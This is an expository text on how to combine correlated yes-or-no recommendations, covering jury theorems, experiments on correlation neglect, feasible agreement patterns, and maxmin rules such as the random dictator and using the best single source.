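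An opinion leader can produce a similar jump. Suppose that each agent adopts the leader's answer with probability r and otherwise follows her own independent evidence, and that everyone, including the leader, is right 70% of the time. When the leader is wrong, an agent is right with probability 0.7(1 − r), which exceeds 1/2 if r is below 0.286. A very large group is almost always right if its members follow the leader 28% of the time, but if they follow the leader 30% of the time, it is right only when the leader is. The correlation, which equals r², is 0.078 in the first group and 0.090 in the second. With 101 agents, the two groups' accuracies are still close, at about 86% and 83%.

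Adding agents may not help at every step, or at all. The formula for the gain from two more independent agents still applies to each kind of case, with α in place of p, and the overall gain is its average over the possible values of α. The gain at α = 0.6 is equal and opposite to the gain at α = 0.4, so the overall gain cannot be negative if every value above 1/2 is at least as likely as its mirror image below 1/2. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this condition a tendency to competence. Under it, majority rule never gets less accurate as the group grows, but its accuracy approaches a limit below 100% if α is sometimes below 1/2. Groups whose evidence misleads them less than half the time meet the condition. The group that is right 49% of the time on hard cases does not, and if it is very large, its majority vote is much less accurate than one member alone.

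### How much correlation a large group can tolerate

All these limits come from a correlation that stays the same as the group grows. If it falls towards zero instead, Condorcet's conclusion returns, and Chebyshev's inequality shows why. For agents who are each right with probability p above 1/2, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ] / (p − 1/2)²

For residents who are right 70% of the time, this bound is about 5.25ρ in a large group. With ρ = 0.2 the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out, but with ρ = 0.01 the error is at most a little over 5%, and it goes to zero if ρ does. Only the average over all pairs matters, so a few strongly correlated pairs don't matter in a large population. Ladha proved a jury theorem of this kind in 1992. According to Kaniovski, it assumes that the average correlation is below a limit, which gets stricter as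 the jury grows.

Pivato extends this result beyond yes-or-no questions to plurality voting, medians, averages and other rules that depend on the mean of the votes. He proves that a suitable rule converges to the correct answer as the population grows if each voter's expected vote indicates the correct answer, the average variance of votes grows more slowly than the population, and the average covariance between voters' errors vanishes. For yes-or-no votes, the yes-share settles on a fixed value in each state only if the average covariance vanishes. Majority rule can occasionally succeed without this, as in the group that was right 51% of the time on hard cases, but only because the yes-share stays on the correct side of 1/2 as it varies.

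Whether the average covariance vanishes as the population grows depends on how the dependence arises. Suppose residents live in clusters of eleven, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each cluster and none between clusters. The effective number is n/6, so 600 residents count as 100 independent ones and 6,000 count as 1,000. A broadcast that gives every pair of residents a correlation of only 0.05 is worse in a large population, because it limits the effective number to 20 however many people reply. Pivato proves more generally that, in social networks where voters correlate only with their direct contacts, the average covariance vanishes if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. The theorem allows for some very well-connected people, but it does not cover a population in which everyone is linked to a fixed share of everyone else.

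An official who knows the clusters can do better than a simple majority vote. Suppose that five residents reply, and three of them share a house and always see the same evidence. The household then decides every majority vote, so the majority is right 70% of the time. If the household instead casts one vote, equal in weight to each of the other two, accuracy rises to 78.4%. Pivato credits Owen (1986) with the general point that an indirect vote, such as an electoral college, can be more accurate than a direct one when voters within subgroups are correlated.

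Pivato also recommends making voters' errors offset one another through diversity of outlook, a free press and the opposing parties of a common-law trial, and he sees no risk of overdoing it. His theorem supports this for large populations whose voters already lean towards the truth. It does not establish how much these institutions cause errors to offset, and opposing parties may also make the people within each party more alike.

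### Treating correlated advice as independent

An official unaware that the advice is correlated will treat yeses from all ten residents as odds of about 4,800 to 1, when a single shared signal would justify only 7 to 3. Even a slight suspicion of a shared source greatly lowers the higher figure. The table assumes that all ten residents see the same signal with some probability, and otherwise have separate evidence.

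| Probability of a shared signal | Odds of state 1 after ten yeses | Probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,784 to 1 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1% | 94 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 1% | 12 to 1 | 0.921 |
| 20% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.730 |
| 100% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.700 |

Ten independent residents rarely all agree, and even in state 1 all ten say yes only 2.8% of the time. A unanimous vote therefore usually comes from a shared signal, even if shared signals are uncommon. In this example, a divided vote rules out a shared signal. When the probability of sharing is 20%, a vote of six to four gives odds of 5.4 to 1 in favour of the majority, which is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote. Replacing the ten residents by their effective number, 3.6, still overstates the evidence from a unanimous yes vote, because 3.6 independent yeses would give odds of about 21 to 1.

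This kind of overconfidence can lead to wrong guesses as well as wrong probabilities. Suppose ten residents who all rely on one signal say yes, while two others with separate evidence say no. An official who treats all twelve as independent sees a lead of eight votes and calculates odds of about 880 to 1 for state 1. But the votes reflect only three pieces of evidence, one for yes and two for no, so the odds for state 1 are 3 to 7 and state 0 is the better guess.

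### Experiments on correlation neglect

People often make this mistake even after being told exactly how the information overlaps. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants at the University of Bonn, mostly students, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Since the second group knew A's estimate, they could work out the other three, so both groups had the same information and should have given the same answers. Participants had to answer control questions about the procedure correctly before starting, and their pay depended on accuracy.

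In one task the true number was 10, and four computers gave estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The first group saw these estimates. The second group saw computer A's estimate of 12 and the average of that estimate with each of the other three, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. These four numbers average 9.88, but averaging them gives A's estimate a weight of 62.5%, when it should have 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Across ten tasks, answers differed between the groups in the direction that double counting predicts, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The mistake lowered earnings by about €2.70, almost half of the average pay that depended on performance.

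Double counting makes the estimates noisier, but it does not bias them on average, because A is as likely to be too high as too low. In the task with 10 items, the double-counted answer happened to be closer to the truth. Averaging the four messages at face value gives the same variance as averaging about 2.3 independent estimates, so it loses over 40% of the information.

Enke and Zimmermann measure the mistake with a number χ that is 0 for someone who removes the overlap completely and 1 for someone who takes the messages at face value. Most participants had a χ near 0 or 1, and those with better school grades and test scores tended to be nearer 0. Their appendix gives the median χ for each version of the experiment, and each row below covers about 47 participants.

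| Version with overlapping messages | Median χ |
|---|---|
| Main version | 0.68 |
| Stakes three times as high | 0.65 |
| Modified design, as a robustness check | 0.39 |
| Participants read the instructions at their own pace | 0.24 |
| Two computers, two messages | 0.00 |
| Two computers, four messages | 0.25 |

In the main version without overlap, the median was 0.05. The mistake therefore appears in several variants, but its size varies a lot, so a single figure for "how much people neglect correlation" would be misleading. Higher stakes made participants take longer without improving their answers. Comparing the last two rows gives the best evidence about the cause. Both needed the same arithmetic, since one message already equalled the correct answer, but participants were more likely to double count with four messages. In another version, participants switched between overlapping and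 separate messages from task to task, and the average χ fell by about 0.25. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the sums but often fail to notice the overlap or to see what they should do about it.

Another experiment used more realistic material. Participants read newspaper reports of a joint forecast of economic growth and of a separate forecast issued at the same time by a German research institute that had contributed to the joint one. Their answers again suggested double counting. In an experimental market, traders saw the true value after every round but showed little sign of learning. None of these experiments used yes-or-no recommendations. In a survey, though, the overlap is harder to see than in the laboratory, because nobody tells the official who shares evidence with whom.

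Mudekereza's *Correlation Neglect in Games* (2025) cites eight papers, published between 2018 and 2024, as evidence that most people neglect correlation. The paper models people who decide what to do by observing a sample of others' actions and who treat correlated observations as independent. In this model, more observations do not correct the mistake, and in some settings they make people worse off. The variance formula shows how false precision can grow with the sample. For 100 residents with ρ = 0.2, an official who assumes independence expects the yes-share to have a standard deviation of 0.046 in each state, but the true figure is 0.21. With 10,000 residents, the official would expect 0.0046, but the true figure would still be about 0.2.

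## Which patterns of agreement are possible

The correlations described so far had specific sources, such as a shared body of evidence or an opinion leader. An official who knows only μ, a and b does not know the source, and a very wide range of agreement patterns is compatible with these three numbers. Arieli and Babichenko prove exactly which patterns are possible for yes-or-no recommendations.

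### The feasibility theorem

Two distributions describe how a group of symmetric agents behaves, one for the yes-share in state 0 and one for state 1. According to the theorem, a pair of distributions is possible if and only if the mean yes-share is a in state 0 and b in state 1.

One direction follows from simple arithmetic. In state 1 each of the n agents says yes with probability b. The expected number of yeses is the sum of these probabilities, nb, however much the answers depend on one another, so the mean yes-share is b. In state 0 the mean yes-share is a for the same reason.

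For the other direction, take any two distributions with means a and b and build a group that produces them. Given the state, draw a yes-share k/n from that state's distribution. Then give a "yes" signal to k of the n agents, with every set of k equally likely, and a "no" signal to the others. Given k, each agent gets a "yes" signal with probability k/n, so averaged over the draws of k, her probability of a "yes" signal is a in state 0 and b in state 1. Bayes' rule therefore gives her the beliefs p2 and p1 that the model requires, she reports her signal truthfully, and the yes-share has the intended distribution.

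With ten agents, the share recommending yes can take eleven values, so eleven probabilities describe its distribution in each state. They must add up to 1 and give the right mean, which leaves nine to choose in each state. An imagined adversary who picks the worst correlation for a given rule can use all of this freedom.

*Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2023) proves a version for agents who differ and whose beliefs can take any value. Each agent's beliefs must be consistent across the states, but any correlation between agents' beliefs is possible within a state. Each agent's accuracy still limits how often two agents can disagree, because they disagree only when one of them is wrong. If each is right with probability r in either state, they can disagree at most 2(1 − r) of the time. This is the 60% already given for the running example, but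 only 10% for agents who are right 95% of the time.

The theorem can also show that a claim about reliability is false even if nobody ever learns the state. Arieli and Babichenko consider nine agents with an even prior whose beliefs are always 1/4 or 3/4, so that each is right 75% of the time. All ten possible counts of yeses, from zero to nine, could be equally likely. But if only the counts from one to eight occurred, each equally often, the agents could not be that reliable. State 0 accounts for half of all cases, and the theorem requires the mean yes-share in those cases to be 0.25, but even the half with the fewest yeses (counts one to four) has a mean of 0.28. Agents who are right 70% of the time could produce this pattern, because for them the required mean is 0.3.

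### How often an informed decision maker can be right

The informed Bayesian knows both distributions and guesses whichever state is more likely given the yes-share. She is right at least as often as one agent, because she could always follow an agent drawn at random. In the running example, she is therefore right at least 70% of the time, and exactly 70% if all the agents share one signal. She is also right 70% of the time with two residents whose evidence is independent. If they agree, she becomes more confident but makes the same guess as after hearing one of them, and if they split, her odds return to even.

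The informed Bayesian is always right if no yes-share occurs in both states, which is possible with three residents. Suppose that in state 0 exactly one of them says yes with probability 0.9 and nobody does with probability 0.1, while in state 1 exactly two say yes with probability 0.9 and all three do with probability 0.1. The mean yes-shares are 0.3 and 0.7, as the theorem requires. Two residents are too few, because the only possible shares are then 0, 1/2 and 1. State 0 needs the share 0 and at least one other to average 0.3, and state 1 needs the share 1 and at least one other to average 0.7, so at least one share occurs in both states. She is then right at most 85% of the time.

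| Three residents, each right 70% of the time | Yeses in state 0 | Yeses in state 1 | Informed Bayesian is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared signal | none (70%) or three (30%) | none (30%) or three (70%) | 70% |
| Independent evidence | none (34%), one (44%), two (19%), three (3%) | none (3%), one (19%), two (44%), three (34%) | 78% |
| Shared signal in state 0 only | none (70%) or three (30%) | two (90%) or three (10%) | 95% |
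| No share in common | none (10%) or one (90%) | two (90%) or three (10%) | 100% |

Every accuracy between 70% and 100% is also possible, because one pattern can change gradually into another and the informed Bayesian's accuracy changes continuously along the way.

An official can reach perfect accuracy with mediocre agents even if they don't coordinate. For example, exactly seven of ten residents could always be right if illness rises in seven of a region's ten districts during a real outbreak and in three otherwise, and one resident of each district replies based on whether illness rose there. If each reply came instead from a district picked afresh at random, the replies would be conditionally independent and the official would be right about 90% of the time. The remaining 10 percentage points come from knowing that the sample covers every district once.

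The informed Bayesian may draw conclusions from the votes that are far from common sense. Take three agents with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9. Suppose that in state 0 exactly one says yes 80% of the time and exactly two do 20% of the time, while in state 1 all say yes 90% of the time and all say no 10% of the time. The means are again right, but three noes prove that the correct answer is yes, because they never occur in state 0.

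### When unanimous advice points the wrong way

The third pattern in the table produces a milder reversal. In state 0, the three residents all say yes with probability 0.3 and all say no with probability 0.7. In state 1, there is a 0.9 probability that exactly two of them, chosen at random, say yes, and a 0.1 probability that all three do. Each resident is right 70% of the time in both states. But a unanimous yes has probability 0.3 in state 0 and 0.1 in state 1, so with an even prior it makes state 0 three times as likely as state 1.

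The table below gives the probability of state 1 as the official hears one resident after another, all of whom say yes.

| Yeses heard so far | Independent evidence | One shared signal | Reversal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

A resident who says yes is responding correctly to her signal. Given that signal, there is a 60% chance that one of the others will say no, in which case state 1 is certain, and a 40% chance that everyone will say yes, in which case the probability of state 1 is 0.25. Her belief in state 1 is the average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

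With four or more residents, unanimity can be wrong every time it occurs. Suppose that in state 0 all ten residents say yes with probability 2/9, and exactly one says yes the rest of the time. In state 1, all ten say no with probability 2/9, and exactly one says no the rest of the time. The average probability of a yes is still 0.3 in state 0 and 0.7 in state 1, but every unanimous vote is wrong. In state 0, such votes can occur at most 30% of the time, because the residents cannot all say yes more often than any one of them does.

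A hidden common failure could turn agreement into bad news. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain and a laboratory test for British clay. The pot is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy, and the test is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, are contaminated with additives that make the test positive 90% of the time regardless of origin. The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests, then falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty, because a contaminated pot is more likely to produce such a long run of positives. It never falls below 50%, since contamination is equally common among British and Italian pots. If four in five contaminated pots were Italian, the probability would fall towards 20%, and a long run of positive tests for British clay would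 be evidence that the pot was Italian.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups, using error rates from eyewitness experiments. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They assume the 1% rate and suspect that the true rate is higher. They also cite the Talmudic rule that acquitted a defendant whom the judges of the Sanhedrin had condemned unanimously. The Talmud's stated reason is that the court must postpone the sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defence, so the rule is weak evidence that its makers had the model's reasoning in mind.

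### Should a group follow its members when they all agree?

With conditionally independent agents, a unanimous yes always favours state 1, because the first yes puts its probability above 1/2 and each further yes raises it. But the official should not simply adopt the agents' own level of confidence. In *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters*, Clemen and Winkler (1990) call the rule that a decision maker should adopt a probability on which two forecasters agree the "unanimity principle". If two residents both put state 1 at 0.7, adopting 0.7 is right if they share a signal, too cautious if their evidence is independent, and too confident in the reversal pattern.

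Sobel (2014), in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, studies groups whose members have the same preferences, allowing any finite number of states and actions. Each member recommends the best action given her own signal, and the group then chooses the best action given all the signals. Sobel proves that, if the information structure is unrestricted, the recommendations place essentially no limit on the group's choice. For any finite list of combinations of recommendations and group decisions, some information structure makes every combination on the list occur with positive probability. The list must leave out actions that would be best only for someone who had ruled out a state completely. An observer who sees a committee unanimously recommend one action and then take another therefore can't conclude that it acted irrationally.

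The proof uses signals whose meaning depends on who else receives them. Suppose a signal usually reaches only one member, in which case yes is correct, but on rare occasions reaches everyone, in which case no is correct. A member who receives it rightly recommends yes, since she is probably the only one who has it. If all the members have it, they all recommend yes, then choose no once they share their signals. The theorem guarantees only that such cases can occur, and they may be very rare. Sobel's group sees the signals themselves, whereas the official in the three-resident pattern can detect the reversal from the votes alone.

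Independence rules out the reversal for two states and two actions, but not every departure from unanimous advice. Suppose a group has to estimate a quantity that is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each member sees it with independent normal noise of variance 1. A member who observes 2 recommends 1, halfway between her signal and the prior mean. If ten members all recommend 1, their pooled estimate should be 20/11, or about 1.8, because ten signals justify moving further from the prior mean than one does. Psychologists have often blamed failed deliberation when juries in experiments award more extreme damages than their members proposed beforehand. Sobel uses this argument to show that correct pooling can also produce such shifts, though it does not show that those juries pooled their evidence correctly.

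An official who cannot tell which of these cases applies might still prefer to follow unanimous advice. De Oliveira and colleagues find that, with two states, a decision maker who guards against the worst possible correlation always follows such advice.

### Signals that are useless alone

The reliability of individual agents may not indicate what they know as a group. Suppose each of two or more agents sees the result of her own fair coin toss, 1 or 0, and the state is 1 if the sum of the results is odd and 0 if it is even. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, use this well-known parity example to show that agents can agree without learning the state. Each agent's belief stays at 1/2 whatever she sees, so all the agents agree from the start, and a guess based on their shared belief is right only half the time, however many of them there are. Even someone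 who knew every result but one would learn nothing about the state. All the results together determine the state, and if the agents reported their results instead of their beliefs, an anonymous count of the 1s would be enough to find it.

Pairwise correlations do not show any of this. With three or more agents, any two coins are independent in both states, as they would be if the coins were unrelated to the state. Beyond the mean, pairwise correlation fixes only the variance of the yes-share. With ten agents, that leaves eight probabilities free in each state.

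Useful signals have the same problem, as Kaniovski's three-person juries showed for a correlation of 0.2, and it remains when the correlation is zero. Suppose three residents are each right 70% of the time and any two of their answers are uncorrelated in both states. Let t be the probability that all three say yes in state 1, and s the probability that they do in state 0. The pairwise condition allows any t from 0.28 to 0.37 and any s from 0 to 0.09, while full independence requires t = 0.343 and s = 0.027. The informed Bayesian's accuracy is 1.1 + s − t, which ranges from 73% to 91%. Three yeses always favour state 1, with odds ranging from about 3 to 1 up to certainty.

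Chebyshev's inequality implies that with zero pairwise correlation the error approaches zero as the group grows, but the decline may be slow. Mossel and colleagues construct a group whose error falls only in proportion to 1/n. In their example with 100 agents, 75 chosen at random receive one answer and the other 25 receive the opposite one. The 75 have the correct answer 99.2% of the time. Each agent is right 74.6% of the time and every pair is uncorrelated in each state, but the official errs about 0.8% of the time even with full knowledge of the pattern. If 100 equally reliable agents were fully independent, majority rule would err less than once in ten million times.

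## The best guarantee when the correlation is unknown

An official who knows μ, a and b but not the correlation could be facing a group whose votes always reveal the state, or a group whose eleven answers are worth no more than one. One way to choose a rule without knowing which is to compare how badly each rule could do. Imagine a game in which the official first commits to an aggregation rule f. An adversary who knows f then picks any information structure that fits μ, a and b. Chance draws the state and the signals, the agents report truthfully, and the official guesses as f prescribes. The rule's *guarantee* is its accuracy in this game:

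guarantee of f = the lowest value, over all possible information structures, of μ · E[f(ν) in state 1] + (1 − μ) · E[1 − f(ν) in state 0]

Economists call a rule with the highest guarantee a *maxmin* rule. The adversary represents the official's ignorance, not a real opponent. A guarantee of 70% means the official will be right at least 70% of the time, however the residents' evidence overlaps.

### One agent's accuracy is both floor and ceiling

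The random dictator rule guesses 1 with probability ν. In state 1 its probability of being right is therefore the average yes-share, which is b under every possible correlation. In state 0 it is 1 − a for the same reason. Whatever the adversary does, the rule's accuracy is

μb + (1 − μ)(1 − a)

This is the accuracy of a single agent, 0.7 in the running example and 0.75 for the agents with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9.

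No rule can guarantee more than one agent's accuracy, because the adversary can always give every agent the same signal. The yes-share is then 0 or 1, so only f(0) and f(1) matter. A unanimous yes gives the official only as much information as one yes, so the probability of state 1 is p2, which is above 1/2, and the official can do no better than guess 1. After a unanimous no, the probability is p1, and the official can do no better than guess 0. An official who makes both guesses is right as often as one agent. Arieli and colleagues give this short proof as the symmetric case of a theorem by de Oliveira and colleagues.

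To apply the rule, the official can draw a reply slip at random and do what it recommends. If the slips carry names, the official could instead always follow the first resident on the register. She is right 70% of the time regardless of who shares her evidence, so the guarantee is the same, and the lottery is needed only when the slips are anonymous. Either way, the official has to settle on the resident or the lottery before reading the answers. The guarantee does not hold if the official reads them first and then picks a resident whose answer looks sensible.

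### Why no other anonymous rule does as well

The proof that the random dictator rule is the only anonymous rule with this guarantee uses two curves around the graph of f. The *concave envelope*, cav f, has the shape of a string pulled tight over the graph, and the *convex envelope*, vex f, has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath it.

In state 0 the adversary wants f(ν) to be as high as possible on average, and may choose any distribution of the yes-share with mean a. By mixing two shares on either side of a, the adversary can reach any point above a on the straight line between the two corresponding points of the graph. The highest point that such mixing can reach is cav f(a). In state 1 the adversary wants f(ν) to be low, and the lowest reachable average is vex f(b). The feasibility theorem allows any pair of distributions with the right means, so the adversary can do both at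 once:

guarantee of f = μ · vex f(b) + (1 − μ) · (1 − cav f(a))

Suppose some rule matches the random dictator's guarantee. It must have f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, since otherwise it would fall short when all agents share one signal. Its graph then passes through both ends of the diagonal f(ν) = ν, so cav f lies on or above the diagonal and vex f lies on or below it. Hence cav f(a) ≥ a and vex f(b) ≤ b, and the rule reaches the guarantee only if both are equalities. A concave curve that lies on or above a straight line and touches it between its two ends must coincide with the line, so f is nowhere above the diagonal. The same argument from below shows that f is nowhere below the diagonal, so f(ν) = ν.

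The adversary can exploit any departure from the rule. Suppose there are eleven residents and f(5/11) rises from 0.45 to 0.55, with the rest of the rule unchanged. In state 0, the adversary has exactly five residents say yes 66% of the time and nobody say yes otherwise, which keeps the average share saying yes at 0.3. The official's accuracy in state 0 falls from 70% to 64%, and the guarantee falls to 67%.

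Arieli and colleagues state that the random dictator is always the unique maxmin rule, but their argument only works if agents sometimes err in both states. If the agents never say yes in state 0, guessing 1 whenever anyone says yes has the same guarantee as the random dictator and does better whenever the agents disagree.

### What majority rule risks

The table compares the two rules for eleven agents in the running example.

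| Correlation | Majority rule | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 92% | 70% |
| One shared signal | 70% | 70% |
| Worst for majority rule | 45% | 70% |

In the last row, when the state is 1, exactly five of the eleven agents say yes with probability 0.55, and all eleven do with probability 0.45. When the state is 0, exactly six say yes with probability 0.55, and none do with probability 0.45. The average yes-shares are 0.7 and 0.3, as required. The adversary makes the majority wrong by one vote as often as these averages allow. Tossing a coin would do better than following the majority, while an informed Bayesian would always be right, since no yes-share occurs in both states.

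The worst-case accuracy of majority rule falls towards 40% as the group grows. No threshold from one yes to eleven guarantees more than 45% accuracy here. With ten agents who have a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, requiring seven yeses is right 96.6% of the time under independence, but guarantees only 59% accuracy when the correlation is unknown.

Arieli and colleagues give an extreme case of this, in which agents are barely better than chance, with a = 1/2 − 1/n, b = 1/2 + 1/n and an even prior. The adversary can put the yes-share just on the wrong side of 1/2 nearly all the time, because a rare unanimous vote for the right answer is enough to keep the average yes-shares at a and b. With 101 agents, majority rule is then right 3% of the time and the random dictator 51%. With 1,001 agents, majority rule is right only 0.3% of the time.

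Such patterns also occur in small groups. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues studied programs that sort items into categories and vote on the answer. They listed all 28 ways in which three programs could each get six out of ten items right. The majority's accuracy ranged from 40% to 90%. It beat the individual 60% in twelve of the patterns, equalled it in eleven and fell below it in five. They add that nobody knows which patterns are most likely in practice, so these counts are not probabilities.

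### When some sources are better than others

For sources of unequal quality, de Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, the highest guarantee comes from using the best single source and ignoring the rest. In their example, a public health agency must decide which patients should get a new Covid treatment. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treating a Covid patient is worth 30, treating a flu patient is worth −20, and not treating is worth 0. Separate studies have measured how often each disease causes each symptom. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and a fever in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together.

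Treating everyone who coughs is worth ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. Treating everyone without a fever is worth ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. If the symptoms were conditionally independent, the best rule would treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, which is worth 8.75. But under the least favourable correlation this rule is worth only 7.5, because up to 60% of flu patients could receive the treatment. The agency can guarantee 8.5 by looking at coughs alone, and no other rule guarantees as much.

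The proof is geometric. Each way of acting on one symptom is a point in a square, whose coordinates are the probability of treating a Covid patient and the probability of treating a flu patient. Treating patients who have a cough gives the point (0.9, 0.5), and treating those without a fever gives (0.5, 0.1). The region for each symptom contains the points for its rule, the opposite rule, treating everyone and treating nobody, along with all random mixtures of these. The agency can always use either symptom or choose between them at random, so it can reach every point in the *convex hull* of the two regions, the smallest shape without dents that contains both.

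With two states, the adversary can always find a correlation that gives the agency nothing beyond this hull. Here it is enough that every patient without a fever coughs:

| Symptoms | Covid patients | Flu patients | Value of treating the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, no fever | 50% | 10% | +6.5 |
| Cough and fever | 40% | 40% | +2 |
| Fever, no cough | 10% | 50% | −3.5 |

An agency that knew this correlation would still treat exactly the patients who cough, so it would gain nothing by taking temperatures. The general proof also uses the fact that the value of a treatment rule is linear across the square. Its maximum over the hull is therefore at a corner, and every corner of the hull is a corner of one of the original regions, so a single source achieves the maximum. If one source is strictly the best and every signal can occur in both states, every maxmin rule uses only that source.

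The theorem also holds when the agency does not know each source's reliability exactly. The agency should then rank the sources by the guarantee each provides on its own. Given an even prior, a doctor who is right exactly 70% of the time in either state ranks above one whose accuracy could be anywhere between 65% and 90%.

### More actions and more sources

With more than two actions, following a single source may no longer be best. Suppose the agency can choose between a conservative treatment worth 0 for either disease, an intermediate one worth 30 for Covid and −20 for flu, and an aggressive one worth 50 for Covid and −50 for flu. de Oliveira and colleagues order the actions by how sure of Covid the agency would have to be to choose them, and split the choice into steps between neighbouring actions. Moving from the conservative to the intermediate treatment gains 30 if the disease is Covid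 and loses 20 if it is flu. Moving from the intermediate to the aggressive one gains a further 20 or loses a further 30. Each step is a choice between two actions, so by the earlier theorem it has a best source.

Coughs give the better guarantee for the first step (8.5 against 6.5) and fevers for the second (3.5 against 1.5). A patient with a cough and no fever gets the aggressive treatment, a patient with a fever and no cough gets the conservative one, and everyone else gets the intermediate one. This rule guarantees 8.5 + 3.5 = 12, whereas either symptom alone guarantees 10. For a patient with neither symptom, using each symptom for its own step would mean taking the second step without the first, which would gain 20 or lose 30 depending on the disease. The intermediate treatment does better than that for either disease, so using it instead doesn't lower the guarantee.

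With n actions, a maxmin rule therefore never needs more than n − 1 sources, even if hundreds are available. It may also ignore the source that is best on its own. In a version of the example with a separate treatment for each disease, relying on a third symptom, headache, is worth 16 to the agency, while relying on cough alone or fever alone is worth 15. But cough is better for deciding on the Covid treatment and fever for deciding on the flu treatment, so using them together in this way guarantees 17.

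That last rule gives neither treatment to a patient who has no cough and no fever, although giving both would be worth 10 whichever disease the patient has. The mistake does not lower the guarantee, because the worst correlation never produces such a patient. So a maxmin rule can choose a poor action in cases that never arise under the worst correlation, and the agency should correct it there. De Oliveira and colleagues show that with two states there is always a maxmin rule whose action lies between the lowest and highest recommendations, so it follows unanimous advice. A Bayesian who believes the sources are independent may go beyond the most extreme recommendation, as Sobel's groups did.

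With two states, recommendations also guarantee as much as the raw evidence. For a yes-or-no decision, this follows from the best-source theorem, because the official would use only one source anyway and needs only its recommendation to decide. An official who could read every resident's diary, but did not know how the diaries were related, could still guarantee only 70%. With three or more states, recommendations can guarantee less than the raw evidence. In one example by de Oliveira and colleagues, each of two sources would recommend the same action whatever it observed, so the recommendations contain no information, but the two observations together reveal the state. The recommendations guarantee 1.1 and the observations guarantee 2.

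These results could explain why people ignore free information. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that if people ignored it because it takes effort to process, they would use more sources when the stakes rose. A decision maker who fears unknown correlation would not, because multiplying every payoff by ten does not change which source is best. The paper cites a finding that only 16% of cancer patients sought a second opinion. This is consistent with its explanation, but patients might also skip a second opinion because they trust their first doctor or cannot easily see another.

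### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The random dictator is 22 percentage points less accurate than majority rule if eleven agents are independent, and nearly 30 points less accurate if there are hundreds. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which correlations the official takes seriously. If the only alternative to independence were a single shared signal, majority rule would be the better choice, since it is right 92% of the time when the agents are independent and 70% when they share a signal. The case for the random dictator therefore depends on correlations in which the agents have useful evidence but most of them are often wrong together.

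The exact pattern in the last row of the table, either five yeses or eleven, looks contrived, but milder versions do not. One example is a group whose members are right 90% of the time on easy cases and 49% on hard ones. If such a group is very large, its majority does little better than a coin toss, though with eleven agents the majority is still right 74% of the time. Knowing that all the dependence comes from a common source does not let the official rule out the worst cases, because de Oliveira and colleagues show that any correlation could come from some common source.

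Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, defend worst-case reasoning in general. They argue that its solution often coincides with what a Bayesian would choose under a "maximum entropy" prior, the belief with the most uncertainty, which few people consider pessimistic. The defence is only partly convincing here. A shared signal is the correlation that leaves the most uncertainty about the state once the replies are known, but conditional independence, under which majority rule is best, leaves the most uncertainty about the replies themselves.

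An official who thinks the random dictator gives up too much accuracy under independence can toss a coin between it and majority rule. With eleven agents, this is right 81% of the time under independence and 57.5% in the worst case. In general, giving up one point of the guarantee raises accuracy under independence by about 0.9 points. An official who put the chance of independence above 53%, and otherwise expected the worst case for majority rule, would do better on average with majority rule alone. The maxmin criterion is meant for officials who cannot name such a probability. Even they might object that it ignores the accuracy they miss when the agents are independent, which a regret criterion would count as a loss.

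Some economists deal with this by choosing, among the rules with the best guarantee, the one that does best under a favoured belief. That does not help here, because only one anonymous rule has the best guarantee. The guarantee itself is not fragile, though, since the random dictator would lose only 2.5 percentage points if the true-yes rate were 0.65 instead of 0.7.

### If the adversary moves after the reports

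So far the adversary has chosen the correlation before anyone reports. Grünwald and Halpern compare this game with one in which the adversary chooses from the same set of distributions after seeing the observation, and show that the best decisions in the two games can differ.

The difference is large in the running example. Suppose that eight of eleven residents say yes. Under some information structures this happens only in state 1, and under others only in state 0, so the probability of state 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true of every other count. An adversary who moves now can make either guess wrong, so the official's best protection is to toss a coin, which is right half the time whatever the survey finds. Hearing only one resident would have guaranteed 70%. If the prior were 0.65 instead of 0.5, always guessing 1 without a survey would be right 65% of the time, and holding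 the survey would reduce this to 50%.

Statisticians call it *dilation* when learning something widens the range of possible probabilities. Walley's example, which Grünwald and Halpern retell, has two tosses of a fair coin where the second may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 1/2. Once the first has landed, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, since the two tosses might be certain to match or certain to differ.

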